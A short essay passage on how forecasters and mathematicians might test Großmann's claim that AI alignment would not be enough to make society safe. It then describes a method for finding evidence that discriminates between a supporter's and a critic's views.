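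No outcome in the next few years would settle Großmann's conclusion that alignment would not be enough to make society safe, because nobody has a perfectly aligned system to release and observe. Mathematicians can still check the proofs he relies on, and forecasters can predict whether groups of agents in a named experiment will behave worse than the same agents alone. If the groups behaved no worse, his argument would lose some support, but his points about changing values and the limits of verification would be unaffected.

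Before giving up on a question, a writer can ask a supporter and a critic of the claim to spend an afternoon looking for an event that both consider at least 20 percentage points more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If they find none, the writer can publish the argument with the events they rejected and why. Someone else may then see how to fix one of them, or notice when a new test or source of evidence makes one usable.
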